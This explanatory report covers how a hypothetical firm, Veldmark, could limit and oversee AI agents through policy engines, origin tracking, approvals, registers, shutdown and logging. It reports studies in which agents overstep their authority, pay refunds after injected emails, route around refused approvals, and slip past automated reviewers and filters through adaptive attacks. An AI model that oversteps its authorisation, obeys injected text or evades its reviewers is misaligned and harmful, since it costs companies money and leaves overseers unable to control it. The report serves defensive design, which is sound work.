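A company can put such rules in a policy engine, a separate program that receives the details of each request and returns a decision to allow or refuse it. Cedar and Open Policy Agent are two examples. A rule at Veldmark might allow a refund if the requester belongs to the support group and the amount is no more than 200 euros and no more than the customer paid.

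Under default denial, the engine refuses any call that no rule permits. The alternative is to list forbidden calls and permit the rest, but then a new tool is unrestricted if someone connects it and forgets to write a rule for it. Default denial blocks the tool until someone writes a rule that permits it. Specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute call default denial at the tool call the most critical pattern in agent security, according to Help Net Security's summary of their guidance.

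AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* describes five levels of maturity. At the lowest level, the agent decides for itself what it may do, which is roughly where Veldmark is now. At the fourth, a policy engine outside the model checks who requested each call and the values in it. AWS warns that some companies validate what users type but not the values a model generates, because they assume a model can't produce bad ones. AWS recommends its own products for the higher levels, but the design doesn't depend on them.

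A policy engine can only check calls that pass through it. If the agent can run commands on a machine that also stores the payment key, it can pay refunds without going through the engine. Rules that check each call separately also don't replace a daily limit on total refunds. AWS advises companies to treat limits on the number of calls as a security control, not just a way to save money.

### A permitted refund to the wrong customer

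The 150-euro refund passes all of ScopeGate's checks. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to refund the customer who wrote about broken shears (case 4471). A fraudster has emailed to say that the complaint now belongs to case 4490, where an accomplice bought 150 euros' worth of tools. Case 4490 is real, the amount is within the limit, and the clerk may refund either customer. A list of permitted customers wouldn't help, because Veldmark has to be able to refund any customer.

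The warning sign is that the case number came from an outsider's email. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is designed to keep track of this. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but none of the emails, and writes the job as a short program.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and makes the tool calls.
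3. When the program needs something from an email, a separate model without tools extracts it.
4. The software attaches a record to each value, showing where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks these records along with the values.

If the clerk had typed "4471", the planning model would have written that number into the program, and no email could have changed it. Since the clerk described the customer instead, the number has to come from the mail. The fraudster can still influence it, but the software tracks where it came from, and Veldmark's policy can block the refund or require the clerk to confirm the case.

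*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent plan freely and checks only where sensitive values came from. Before the task starts, a model that reads only trusted input sets a rule for each such value. The rule might require the value to appear in the user's request, in a message from an authenticated sender whom the user named, or in a protected record. Ordinary software then enforces the rules.

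The choice of rule matters. If Veldmark accepted any case number from its own records, case 4490's number would qualify as soon as the agent opened the case. Veldmark would have to accept only a number supplied by the clerk, who would have to look it up. This still wouldn't help if the clerk typed the wrong number.

Checks on single calls also can't easily enforce a requirement that covers the whole job, such as closing every case the agent opens. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to test the planned program against such requirements before it runs, so the planning model can repair a faulty plan first. This would suit Veldmark if, for example, every large refund needed approval beforehand and a case note afterwards.

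### What tracking origins costs

Tracking where data came from also blocks legitimate work. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that such designs have reduced task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences using attacks that adapt to each one. CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

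ROPE appears to interfere less with the agent's work. In a harder set of tasks with GPT-4o mini, the agent completed 46.7% with no defence and 36.7% with ROPE, while the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 49.6% to 0.3%. With three other defences, it completed between 6.7% and 18.3%. ROPE's developers ran this comparison, and several of them also worked on *AutoDojo*, so an independent test would be valuable. GPT-4o mini is old and failed more than half the tasks even without a defence, so the drop in completed tasks could be quite different for a current model.

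The difficulty is greatest when the user leaves the choice of action to outside content, as the clerk does with "deal with anything routine". According to Kolluri and colleagues, a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return, so the planning model would have little to plan. Their work builds on FIDES, which lets the agent read the outside text but restricts what it may do afterwards. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, reports no successful injections on AgentDojo with FIDES's policies switched on.

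Vague requests are also the most vulnerable to attack when there is no defence. In *AutoDojo*, a standard attack on undefended GPT-4o mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the request did not specify the action, compared with about 64% and 43% for the two more specific kinds of request.

Labels can also spread too far, a problem called label creep. Once an agent has read payroll, a cautious system treats everything it later produces as payroll data, and may block harmless emails for the rest of the day. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated label creep in groups of agents, without using any language models. Limiting sensitive tools to particular agents reduced the spread, which is another reason for Veldmark to separate finance from support. Using more agents also helped, but the number of connections to monitor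 can grow with the square of the number of agents. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 have 190.

No arrangement prevented label creep entirely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that companies also need a controlled way to remove labels. At Veldmark, someone in finance might confirm that a monthly total reveals nobody's salary before removing its label.

### Going beyond the request without an attacker

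An agent can follow every rule on tools and values and still do something nobody asked for. Suppose the clerk asks which refunds are due, and the agent lists them and then pays them. The clerk is allowed to issue each refund, and each goes to the right customer, but the clerk only wanted a list.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models overstep in this way, using 286 tasks developed from 44 documented cases. Each task has an "authorization contract" that sets out the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions go beyond it. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but not post from the user's account. The test software allows both actions, so whether the agent posts depends only on the model. A simulated user answers any questions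 the agent asks.

Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 in three harnesses, with low and high reasoning effort. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations.

| Comparison | Share of runs in which the agent overstepped |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Ordinary pressure or malicious injection, in 87 matched pairs of tasks | 23.5% or 17.6% |
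| Overstepping would or would not cause direct harm, in 91 matched pairs | 17.9% or 20.8%, not a significant difference |
| Agent asked the user before finishing, or didn't | 14.0% or 21.6% |

Ordinary pressures caused more overstepping than attacks did, so Veldmark would still have this problem if it kept all outside mail away from the agent. Checking whether the agent finished the job wouldn't reveal the problem, because 19.1% of the runs that completed the task included an action outside the instruction. The link between asking the user and less overstepping remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. But agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to recognise, so the result doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping.

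Zhang and colleagues go too far in inferring that someone who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. They built the tasks around known cases of overstepping and included the pressures behind them, so everyday requests might produce a much lower rate. On the other hand, the test counted only the actions listed in each contract, so it could have missed other oversteps. An AI model scored the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97% of its judgements about authority.

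Veldmark could prevent the unwanted refunds by giving the agent read-only access whenever the clerk asks a question. It can have a person approve actions that are harder to anticipate.

### Which actions need a person

If the agent asks for approval too often, people stop reading the requests, but if it asks too rarely, irreversible mistakes get through. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes a sequence of three decisions. The software blocks actions that are always forbidden, allows those that are low-risk, and sends the rest to a person. It classifies them by whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage a mistake would do. Veldmark might apply this as follows:

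| Action | Can Veldmark undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach an email to a case | Yes | Very small | Allow |
| Refund up to 200 euros on a case the clerk named | Only if the customer pays it back | Small, with a daily total | Allow |
| Refund more than 200 euros | Only if the customer pays it back | Up to 5,000 euros | Finance manager approves |
| Change a supplier's account | Yes, until the next payment | 80,000 euros for Brandt | Someone in finance approves after a phone call |
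| Email payroll to an outside address | No | Every salary disclosed | Refuse |

The specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute would send high-impact actions to a person no matter how confident the system is. This is sensible because a well-written fraudulent email could make a model more confident. If the finance manager requests a large refund herself, a colleague should approve it, because her own approval would not be an independent check.

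### What the approver must see

Many approval requests give people little information to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most requests in current products show a raw command on a single line. Some products ask whether to allow the action without giving any context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files and linked 31 of them to uninformative requests. Even a short command can be hard to judge. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

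At Veldmark, "Allow the agent to update the supplier record?" would be a poor request. A better one would give the finance manager these details:

- The payout account for Brandt would change, with the old and new numbers side by side.
- The new number came from an email that arrived on Tuesday from an address not on file.
- Nobody has recorded a phone call to confirm it.
- The next payment is 80,000 euros, due at the end of the month.
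- The original request was to bring the supplier records up to date.

Ordinary software should fill in these details from the proposed call and Veldmark's records, because an injected instruction could make the model describe the change as harmless. Kolluri and colleagues similarly suggest showing where the data came from, since an attacker can't alter the labels that the tracking software assigns.

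### Reaching the approver by another route

The request should go to the finance manager through a channel that the person directing the agent can't use, such as an app on her phone that she has to unlock. The ServiceNow agent and the agent that wiped its email set-up in *Agents of Chaos* both accepted confirmation from the same person who had asked for the action.

The approval should also apply to only one exact call. Otherwise, if the manager approved a refund of 1,000 euros on case 4480, the agent could use her approval for a different case. The software can prevent this by storing the tool, the values and the requester with her decision, and running only that call. If she doesn't answer within a set time, the software should treat the request as refused.

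When someone refuses an agent's request, the refusal should also cover other ways of achieving the same purpose. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes a person who refused several requests, then watched the agent continue with another approach and couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. If the manager declines the 1,000-euro refund, Veldmark's agent might propose five refunds of 200 euros, each small enough to need no approval. A limit on the total refunded per case would prevent this.

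### Approving by habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that people approve 97% of its coding agent's permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because an attentive reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of the requests were reasonable.

A controlled study by Anthropic is stronger evidence. Researchers had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one of the approval requests with a dangerous command disguised as routine. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, but those who had already answered 50 or more requests caught it only about 5% of the time. A finance manager handling her employer's money has more to lose than a paid tester, so she might do better. But the decline over a session suggests that Veldmark should send her a few important requests rather than dozens.

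People may also keep approving requests because they feel pressure to finish their work, as *Let the Agent Do It?* points out, so a company shouldn't take repeated approval as a sign that they trust the agent. Some users turn the requests off altogether. Eighty of the reports about agents and files involved actions that the software approved automatically, a setting some users had chosen to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

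Tracking where data came from can reduce the number of approval requests, because people need to approve only the calls the policy can't clear. Kolluri and colleagues compared agents on the same tasks using o3-mini. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals in the tasks it completed. Adding basic origin tracking reduced this to 32, and FIDES needed 19. The approach assumes the person reviewing the remaining requests would stop an attack, which is more plausible for 19 requests than for 48.

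Kolluri and colleagues also let people approve a source instead of each action. If a trusted email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once and the agent can carry out all ten. But anything hidden in the email then counts as trusted too. Veldmark could allow this kind of approval for a list the finance manager wrote herself, but not for a supplier's message.

### Automated reviewers and how they fail

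Another model can review an agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks proposed actions and blocks those it flags as risky. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the mode as a response to approval fatigue. The older alternatives to manual approval were a restricted environment, which takes work to maintain, and a setting that skips approval entirely.

An automated reviewer has the advantage that it doesn't get tired. In the study with paid testers, auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands, and its rate didn't fall during long sessions. However, Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison, and the testers were reviewing a stream of routine requests, which is when people do worst. The study doesn't show that a classifier would do better than a finance manager who reviews three well-explained requests a day.

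Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites less favourable figures from Anthropic's own tests. Auto mode missed 17% of real actions in which the agent overstepped, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. If Veldmark's agent made 1,000 harmless calls a day, auto mode would wrongly block about four of them, which is tolerable. But missing about one harmful action in six would be far too risky for payout accounts. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

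Reviewers also make mistakes when they lack information. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the classifier may allow a risky action if the user's intention is ambiguous or the classifier doesn't know enough about the environment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark with deliberately ambiguous prompts, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority. At Veldmark, a reviewer can't enforce the clerk's refund limit if it doesn't know what the limit is.

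An attacker may be able to mislead the reviewer as well as the agent. In *AutoDojo*, a filter that blocked every standard attack on GPT-4o mini let 28% through once the attacks adapted to it. Against DRIFT, a defence that uses a model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, the attack success rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. A reviewer that reads the same email as the agent may be misled by the same lie, so their mistakes aren't independent. Veldmark could show the reviewer only the clerk's request and the proposed call. This would keep out the fraudster's text, apart from any values in the call, but the reviewer would also have less information about why the agent proposed it.

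Veldmark could reasonably use an automated reviewer for replies to customers, where a missed mistake usually does little harm and nobody has time to read every message. Someone still has to phone the supplier about Brandt's account, because reviewing the email can't establish whether Brandt has really changed banks.

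## How organisations set and enforce the rules

Somebody at Veldmark has to decide who phones Brandt, who keeps the list of confirmed account numbers, and who checks that both jobs are being done. Software can enforce a refund limit of 200 euros, but a person has to set the limit and change it when the clerk's job changes. Much of this work is ordinary record-keeping.

### A register with an owner for each agent

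Veldmark can't restrict an agent it doesn't know about, so it starts with a register of its agents. OpenAI advises companies to list pilots as well as finished deployments, and to record each agent's accountable owner and business purpose, the systems it can reach and the actions it can take. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, also uses the register to control access. An agent or key that isn't in it gets no access, and the company regularly compares the entries with the agents that are running.

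A register kept in a spreadsheet can't by itself stop unregistered agents from making payments. If a developer at Veldmark builds another agent and gives it a payment key, the payment system will accept the key even if the agent isn't listed. To prevent this, Veldmark would have to issue keys only to agents in the register.

Suppose Veldmark has now split its agent in two and kept a separate night job for filing mail. Its register might look like this:

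| Agent | Purpose | Owner | Systems | Largest effect without a further decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Answer customers and issue small refunds | Head of support | Support mailbox, cases, payment system | Refunds of 200 euros each, up to 3,000 euros a day in total |
| Finance agent | Answer payroll queries, issue larger refunds, prepare supplier changes | Managing director | Payroll, cases, supplier records, payment system | Salaries shown to the finance manager, and refunds within the same daily total |
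| Night job | Attach new mail to cases | Head of support | Support mailbox, cases | Mail filed under the wrong case |

The finance manager knows the work best, but she also uses the finance agent most, so if she owned it she would be approving her own access. Microsoft recommends making the owner responsible for both approvals and incident response. The owner therefore needs the authority to switch the agent off, and a deputy who can do so during holidays.

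### Who can direct it and what it reads

The owner then needs two lists. The first covers everyone and everything that can start the agent or change its instructions, including scheduled jobs and other agents. The second covers who can write the text the agent reads, which Veldmark can work out by checking each tool that returns text. For the support agent, this list includes customers, suppliers, strangers, colleagues who add case notes, and anyone who can edit the refund policy.

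Organisations can easily overlook other agents and outside components. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to contracts, email and financial systems. The company checks the agent's permissions only when deploying it, and other agents gradually begin to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool the agent uses and gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

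In another of their scenarios, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks an agent to install a security patch on all devices and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both. Installing patches is the agent's job, so a list of its approved tasks would not reveal the problem. The company also needs to specify what each person may ask the agent to do.

### Veldmark's table of users and channels

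The table below collects the limits from the earlier examples. "Nothing" means the person can't direct the agent, although the agent may still read what they write.

| User and channel | Permitted reads | Permitted actions | Approval | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support clerk, staff chat | Cases and support mail | Refund up to 200 euros, prepare larger refunds, email the customer's address on file | None for small refunds if the clerk named the case. Otherwise the clerk confirms each one. The finance manager approves larger refunds | Clerk, agent, case, amount, and source of the case number |
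| Finance manager, direct message | Cases, payroll, supplier records | Refund up to 5,000 euros, prepare a change of supplier account | A finance colleague for refunds above 200 euros, and for account changes after a phone call | Manager, agent, approver, old and new values. For payroll, the records opened but not the salaries |
| Warehouse employee or visiting contractor, any channel | Nothing | Nothing | No exceptions through the chat | Refused attempt |
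| Administrator, settings page | Settings and test cases | Change instructions, tools and user groups | The agent's owner | Old and new settings, administrator and owner |
| Customer, mailbox or web form | Nothing | Nothing. A message can lead only to a draft reply or proposed refund | A clerk, for each reply or refund | Sender's address, whether the mail system verified it, and case |
| Supplier, mailbox or web form | Nothing | Nothing. New bank details create a task for finance | Someone in finance, after phoning the number on file | Sender's address, who phoned, when, and the result |
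| No user, night job | New mail | Attach mail to cases | None | Job's identity, message and case |

The cell that gives customers no permitted actions is debatable. A customer is entitled to cancel her order before it ships, and if she has to wait for a clerk, the parcel may leave first. As a compromise, Veldmark's agent could reply with a link to her account on the website, where she signs in and cancels the order herself. She gets a quick answer, and her email still can't direct the agent. This is better than letting the agent cancel an order whenever the request comes from the address on file, because somebody else may control that mailbox and the rule would give some authority to a channel that anyone can write to.

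What the log should record about payroll is also debatable. Including the agent's full answer would make a leak easier for an investigator to assess, but it would also reveal salaries to everyone who can read the log, including the administrator, who has no right to see payroll. OpenAI advises companies to keep references and details of decisions while minimising sensitive content. Veldmark could therefore log which payroll records the agent opened, for whom, and where it sent the answer. If the investigator needs the figures, someone authorised to see payroll can look them up. This more limited log won't show whether the agent misquoted a salary, but that seems an acceptable limitation.

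### Approving an agent for use

An agent's maker is likely to test what they intended it to do, so somebody else should approve its publication. At Veldmark, the owner could require evidence from a few tests:

1. The clerk asks the finance agent for payroll, and the harness refuses before the model reads the request.
2. A test email in Brandt's name gives new bank details, and the only result is a task for finance.
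3. Nobody answers an approval request for a refund of 3,000 euros, and the payment system doesn't pay it.
4. Someone tells the finance agent to email payroll to an outside address, and the call fails.
5. The administrator stops the support agent and revokes its keys halfway through a batch of test refunds, and no more refunds go out.

The last two resemble the drills that OpenAI wants companies to run before they give an agent broad autonomy. OpenAI also tells companies to document who responds to an incident and what must happen before the agent resumes work.

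Passing these tests before launch gives limited assurance, so it makes sense to begin with a small group, such as two clerks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend increasing access in stages and reducing it after failures. They warn that current security tests only partly reflect real conditions and can give different results after minor changes in wording.

### When the rules need another review

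A change to a tool, channel or audience can invalidate an earlier approval. If Veldmark lets the support agent send text messages, data can leave by another route, and the owner must repeat the three-capability check. Adding a chat window to the website would let customers direct the agent, so their row in the table would be out of date. If Veldmark adds seasonal staff to the support group so that they can look up parcels, those staff can also issue refunds.

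An update can change what a tool does without anyone at the company requesting it. OpenAI warns that a read-only tool connection may gain the ability to write this way, and recommends blocking the new function until the responsible person has reviewed it. Checking tools in combination takes longer as their number grows. Eight tools make 28 pairs, and a ninth adds eight more. Veldmark could check these by hand, but a company with 100 tools would have 4,950 pairs and would need to focus on those that combine sensitive data or outsiders' text with a consequential action.

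Microsoft recommends regular access reviews and new approval after a significant change. It warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice. The extra access the clerk has while covering for finance should therefore be set to expire on 31 August.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its credentials

Suppose a clerk notices Veldmark's support agent refunding customers who never complained. Veldmark can stop the agent, revoke its payment credential, or do both.

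| What Veldmark does | What ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the running task | The model's proposals for new tool calls | Refunds already in the payment system's queue, and any helper agent with its own token |
| Revokes the payment credential | New refunds under that credential | The agent's other work, such as emails telling customers their money is on its way |
| Does both | New work by this task and new refunds under that credential | Queued refunds, helper agents, and tokens that another system accepts until they expire |

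Stopping only an agent's current task leaves the agent able to start again. If a timer relaunches it, its payment credential will still work. OpenAI therefore wants responders to be able to stop the task and revoke the agent's credentials, then confirm that any work the agent passed to other systems has ended. Microsoft similarly wants a shutdown mechanism that invalidates credentials and tokens, and advises companies to practise using it.

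People may also respond too slowly. If the agent issues one 200-euro refund every ten seconds, it pays out 1,200 euros a minute, so half an hour's delay would cost 36,000 euros. Veldmark's daily limit of 3,000 euros would stop the refunds after two and a half minutes, even if nobody had noticed a problem.

Automatic responses can also do harm. If unusual activity shut the agent down completely, a fraudster could disrupt customer service by sending a lot of strange mail. OpenAI recommends limiting automatic responses to narrow steps that the company using the agent has approved in advance. Veldmark could automatically suspend refunds and let the head of support decide whether to suspend the whole agent.

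Retiring an agent permanently takes more work than stopping it in an emergency. Veldmark has to cancel the agent's scheduled jobs, revoke all its credentials and remove it from the lists of agents that others may call. It should also delete stored memory that no later investigation will need. Otherwise, a replacement agent could inherit the false note about Brandt's bank.

### Investigating what happened

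OpenAI defines an agent incident as a failure or misuse that creates, or could plausibly create, an unauthorised effect. A blocked attempt to change Brandt's account can therefore count as an incident even though Veldmark loses nothing. OpenAI bases severity on what changed, what remains active and whether other agents may have the same weakness.

Suppose the agent has refunded 150 euros on case 4490 after a fraudster's email substituted that number for 4471. Veldmark needs to trace the refund back through the agent and its task to the clerk's request, and to the email that supplied the wrong number. OpenAI's minimum log covers these points:

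- who started the task, which agent did it and what the task was
- the relevant context and policy, with sensitive content removed or reduced
- the tool call and its destination
- any approval and the decision to allow or block the call
- the result and its actual effect.

Microsoft also wants logs to include the time and an identifier that connects records from different systems. It warns that logging only the model's replies can create an audit trail that looks complete but is useless in an investigation. At Veldmark, such a log might contain "I refunded the customer with the broken shears" but no case number.

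An agent's account of its own work can also be wrong. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber recommends recording the agent's actions at system level in a store it can't alter, then checking its claims against those records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want agents to have no write access to logs. They recommend holding any request to delete audit records until a person approves it. This would have protected the firewall logs in their insider scenario.

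A company can keep excellent logs and still miss an incident. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security company Embroidery, told ITPro that OpenAI had all the logs of its agents' recent intrusions but didn't catch them. His test is whether a company would notice an incident. Veldmark could check this by having a clerk request payroll every few weeks and seeing whether anyone follows up the refused attempts.

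OpenAI divides the response into stopping, containing, recovering and learning. For case 4490, Veldmark would stop the task and block refunds where the case number came from an email. It would then try to recover the 150 euros and check earlier refunds for the same pattern. As a lasting change, it might add the fraudster's email to the tests an agent must pass before publication.

### Which duties move to the provider

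Veldmark has an enterprise-managed agent if it runs its own harness with an outside model, and a platform-managed agent if it rents an agent platform. Some responsibilities move to the provider, but OpenAI leaves decisions about people and authority with the company in both cases.

| Duty | Enterprise-managed agent | Platform-managed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decide who may direct the agent and which actions need approval | Company | Company |
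| Run and secure the harness | Company | Provider |
| Keep one customer's agent separate from another's | Company, for its own systems | Provider, for the platform |
| Protect stored credentials | Company | Provider, if the platform stores them |
| Limit what those credentials permit | Company | Company |
| Operate the model and process the text sent to it | Model provider | Provider |
| Supply evidence after an incident | Company for its systems, model provider for its service | Both, according to which systems each controls |

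Many deployments combine the two. If a rented agent uses a connector on Veldmark's server to reach payroll, Veldmark still has to secure the connector. Responsibility for dealing with the ServiceNow flaw was also split. Only ServiceNow could replace the shared secret, but each customer could switch off agents it didn't use.

Veldmark should find out before an incident what evidence its provider can supply. A record that "the agent read payroll" won't identify the clerk who made the request unless Veldmark or the provider also recorded the clerk's identity. OpenAI sells agent services, so it has an interest in how companies and their providers divide these duties. Veldmark's contract may divide them differently, particularly for log retention, incident notice and help with investigations.

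### Official guidance and what is binding

The joint guidance is the most detailed official advice here, but it doesn't create a legal duty. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, published it on 1 May with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the agencies of the other four countries. The NSA says organisations are "encouraged" to adopt the measures, and the document's disclaimer describes it as general material that readers shouldn't treat as legal advice.

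In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that NIST started a programme in February to develop standards and guidance for agents, covering identity, security and how they work together. In a concept paper from the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked for public comment on how companies should identify agents and issue and revoke their keys. The paper poses questions, so companies can't comply with it as they might with a finished standard. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses. His talk on NIST's next steps is scheduled for 10 November.

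NIST also sought comments on agent security in a separate request for information. Its *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that agents create new threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption. Respondents also thought that established security principles still apply but need adapting. The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, published its own analysis of the submissions, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). It found that common requests, which are not NIST requirements, included limited credentials, fixed policy checks, monitoring with a way to undo actions, and more human oversight for riskier work.

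| Guidance | What it offers on controlling who directs an agent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance from the five countries | A register, checks on callers' identities, minimum privileges, and approval rules set by people | Advice |
| NIST's concept paper | Questions about identifying agents and managing their access | Consultation |
| NIST's analysis of responses | A summary of respondents' views on threats and defences | Evidence for future work |
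| OpenAI's checklist | Named owners, task-limited authority, reviews after changes, and plans for intervention | Vendor's advice |

OpenAI's checklist is easier for a company to start with because it fits on one page. The joint guidance covers more, including insiders and agents that trust each other, but it doesn't clearly rank its dozens of recommendations. A small company might reasonably postpone cryptographic proof that an agent is running unmodified code, but not limits on who can access payroll. Neither document provides a ready-made table of users, channels and actions. For a list of attacks to plan for, the joint guidance refers companies to OWASP, an open software security project that publishes a top ten for agentic applications.

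In its client alert *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring predicts that compliance demands will grow and advises companies to keep records of how they reduced the risks. This prediction does not itself create a legal duty, but existing laws can still apply to what an agent does. Practitioners interviewed by ITPro point to data protection and stress that a company remains accountable for an agent it selected, connected and authorised. Veldmark should therefore get legal advice on its payroll and customer data, even though the joint guidance is voluntary.

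### What companies report

ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* describes a Salt Labs survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals. Of these, 49.8% had confirmed or suspected that an agent in their organisation took an unintended, unexpected or unauthorised action in the previous year. More than half of that group reported an unauthorised call to an outside service or transaction, and more than four in ten reported changed or deleted data.

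The figure, which ITPro presents as agents "going rogue", covers several different problems. An agent that followed instructions in a stranger's email and one that renewed a subscription without being asked would both count, as would incidents that respondents only suspected. The survey can't show how often the wrong person directed an agent. Salt Labs belongs to Salt Security, which sells agent security and so benefits from alarming results.

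Only 12.5% of survey respondents could consistently trace every agent's path from the initial instruction to the outcome, and more than 60% thought they would need hours or days to reconstruct what one agent had done the day before. Only 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that began behaving unexpectedly. Most of the rest would have to intervene by hand or take the whole application offline. Veldmark's daily refund limit would be particularly valuable to a company that can't stop an agent automatically.

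IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) covers 602 organisations that had data breaches. About one in five reported an attack on its AI models or applications, and 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls. Breaches involving prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. Common causes included compromised connections to other software and badly configured cloud systems.

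The 92% would mean little if nearly all companies lacked such controls, but IBM also reports that 40% of organisations used access controls on AI models and data. If the two figures refer to the same controls and all 602 organisations, about 4% of those with controls had an AI-related breach, compared with about 30% of those without. That assumption may be wrong. The difference could also arise because companies judge their controls inadequate only after a breach, or because those with good AI controls have better security generally.

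IBM's sample contains only breached organisations, and its AI category includes applications that aren't agents, so neither percentage estimates the risk to an ordinary company that uses an agent. IBM also sells security products. Still, the findings support considering access and connected systems as well as the choice of model. Fewer than half the organisations were actively securing non-human identities, such as the accounts that agents use.

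### Low-risk work or wider access

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In August, the Directorate (2026) repeated this advice for individuals after an agent removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's request. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it.

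The case for this limit is strong where a mistake is permanent and tests can't establish that the agent is safe. But a strict reading would rule out Veldmark's finance agent and probably much of its support agent's work, because customer cases contain personal data. The joint guidance recommends human approval for high-impact actions, so it seems to expect that some companies will go beyond low-risk work. It doesn't explain how a company should decide when it has enough protection to do so.

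OpenAI favours widening access as a company gathers evidence that its limits work. Like Surapani and colleagues, it warns that burdensome controls can push employees towards less governed tools. If a clerk at Veldmark switched to a private agent, the company's refund limits would not apply and it would have no useful log.

Unapproved AI use is a problem, but there is less evidence that strict rules cause it. TechCentral.ie's *As data breaches grow costlier, ungoverned AI creates new risks* reports from the IBM study that the share of security incidents involving unapproved AI more than doubled in a year to 43%, but more than two-thirds of the organisations had no governance process to limit such use. This suggests that unapproved AI also spreads where rules are weak or absent, so abandoning strict rules wouldn't necessarily reduce it.

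Veldmark can make the approved route easier without giving an agent payroll access. It could offer all staff an agent that answers questions about company policies, respond to requests for new tools within a week, and let employees register agents they have already built without being punished for it. It should still block unregistered agents from the mailbox and payment system, since some people will find even a week too long.

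The support agent could sensibly start by drafting replies, then move on to issuing small refunds on cases a clerk has named. If Veldmark checked 600 refunds and found no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on the mistake rate under similar conditions would be about 0.5%. This might justify letting more clerks use the agent, but not letting it act on refund requests from strangers, because the test may not have included any fraudsters trying to mislead it.

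Payroll is a harder decision. Reading payroll data through the finance agent goes beyond the agencies' advice, and Veldmark would need to restrict the agent to finance staff, keep outsiders' text away from it and block outgoing email. If that is too difficult, the manager can use the ordinary payroll screen.

Veldmark has even less reason to let an agent handle changes to supplier accounts. The agencies advise companies to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including removing unnecessary processes. If Veldmark changes only ten supplier accounts a year, somebody in finance can phone each supplier and enter the new number in an ordinary form. This takes a few minutes, and no agent has to read anyone's email.
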